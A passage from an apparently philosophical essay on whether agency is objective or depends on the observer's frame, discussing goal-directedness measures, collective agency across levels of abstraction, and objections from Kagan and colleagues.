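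Observers who describe a system differently may still agree on some facts about its agency. The goal-directedness score that MacDermott and colleagues define stays the same if we multiply all the rewards by a constant or add a constant to them. They had to design it that way, because a simpler method would have scored a mouse as more goal-directed when its cheese was worth two points than when it was worth one. The score therefore doesn't depend on the units of the goal, but it may still depend on which variables the observer chooses and where they draw the system's boundary.

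Observers whose models include both the room temperature and the heater will also agree that the heater comes on below 19 degrees, and that it would still do so if somebody rewired it to cool the room. These facts don't depend on calling anything an agent. But observers can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent, so these facts are at most part of a definition of agency.

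Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) come closer to a rule for moving between frames in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, which asks when several agents form a single larger one. They give a behavioural criterion, that a group is an agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. One of their examples is the learning program with an actor and a critic, which contains two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. Neither part tries to maximise the true reward, but the whole program does. They explain this by showing that the coarser model simplifies the detailed one while preserving the causal relationships.

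They also prove that "non-trivial" agency can't emerge at a higher level of abstraction, so correctly simplifying a model may merge agents but can't produce agency where the detailed model has none. A constraint like this would make frames less arbitrary, but how much less depends on what "non-trivial" means. In their definition, a non-trivial agent responds rationally to some utility function and behaves differently in at least two settings of the rest of the system. The clockwork mouse doesn't qualify because it behaves the same in every setting. But if the utility function rates all outcomes equally, every response is rational, so as the definition stands, a stream that divides differently when its bed is softer could qualify. The frames may then have in common only that something in the system adjusts to something else.

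### Would agency still be objective?

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of the perspective, not the system, and "could no longer serve as an objective feature". They want to know which systems have agency partly because people may otherwise hold the wrong things responsible, or treat something as a moral agent because it behaves like one.

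An obvious answer is that a property can involve a relation and still be objective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and neither fact depends on anyone's perspective. Similarly, others can check the claim that a thermostat is an agent relative to a stated boundary, set of variables, principle for goals and standard of adaptation.

This answer is less satisfying for the uses Kagan and colleagues have in mind. If every frame were equally good, a manufacturer who wanted to avoid blame for a machine could choose a frame in which the machine is the agent, and the victims could choose one in which the manufacturer is. Each claim would be objectively true relative to its frame, and the dispute would continue. So the objection counts against the claim that the commitments are arbitrary, but much less against the claim that we need some commitments.

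Kagan and colleagues face the same problem, because their own necessary condition for agency depends on what we count as a system's state and what we count as its rule. They could choose and defend a standard for this, but they would still be using a frame.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a related criticism of approaches that interpret systems from outside, including the work of Biehl and Virgo. It argues that such interpretations may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. The alternative is to look for agency in the system's own laws, including laws that hold for a coarse-grained description and don't follow from the laws of its parts. If such laws exist, they hold without an observer. But the parts of any system can be grouped in many ways, so the theory also has to explain why the laws of one grouping matter more than those of another.
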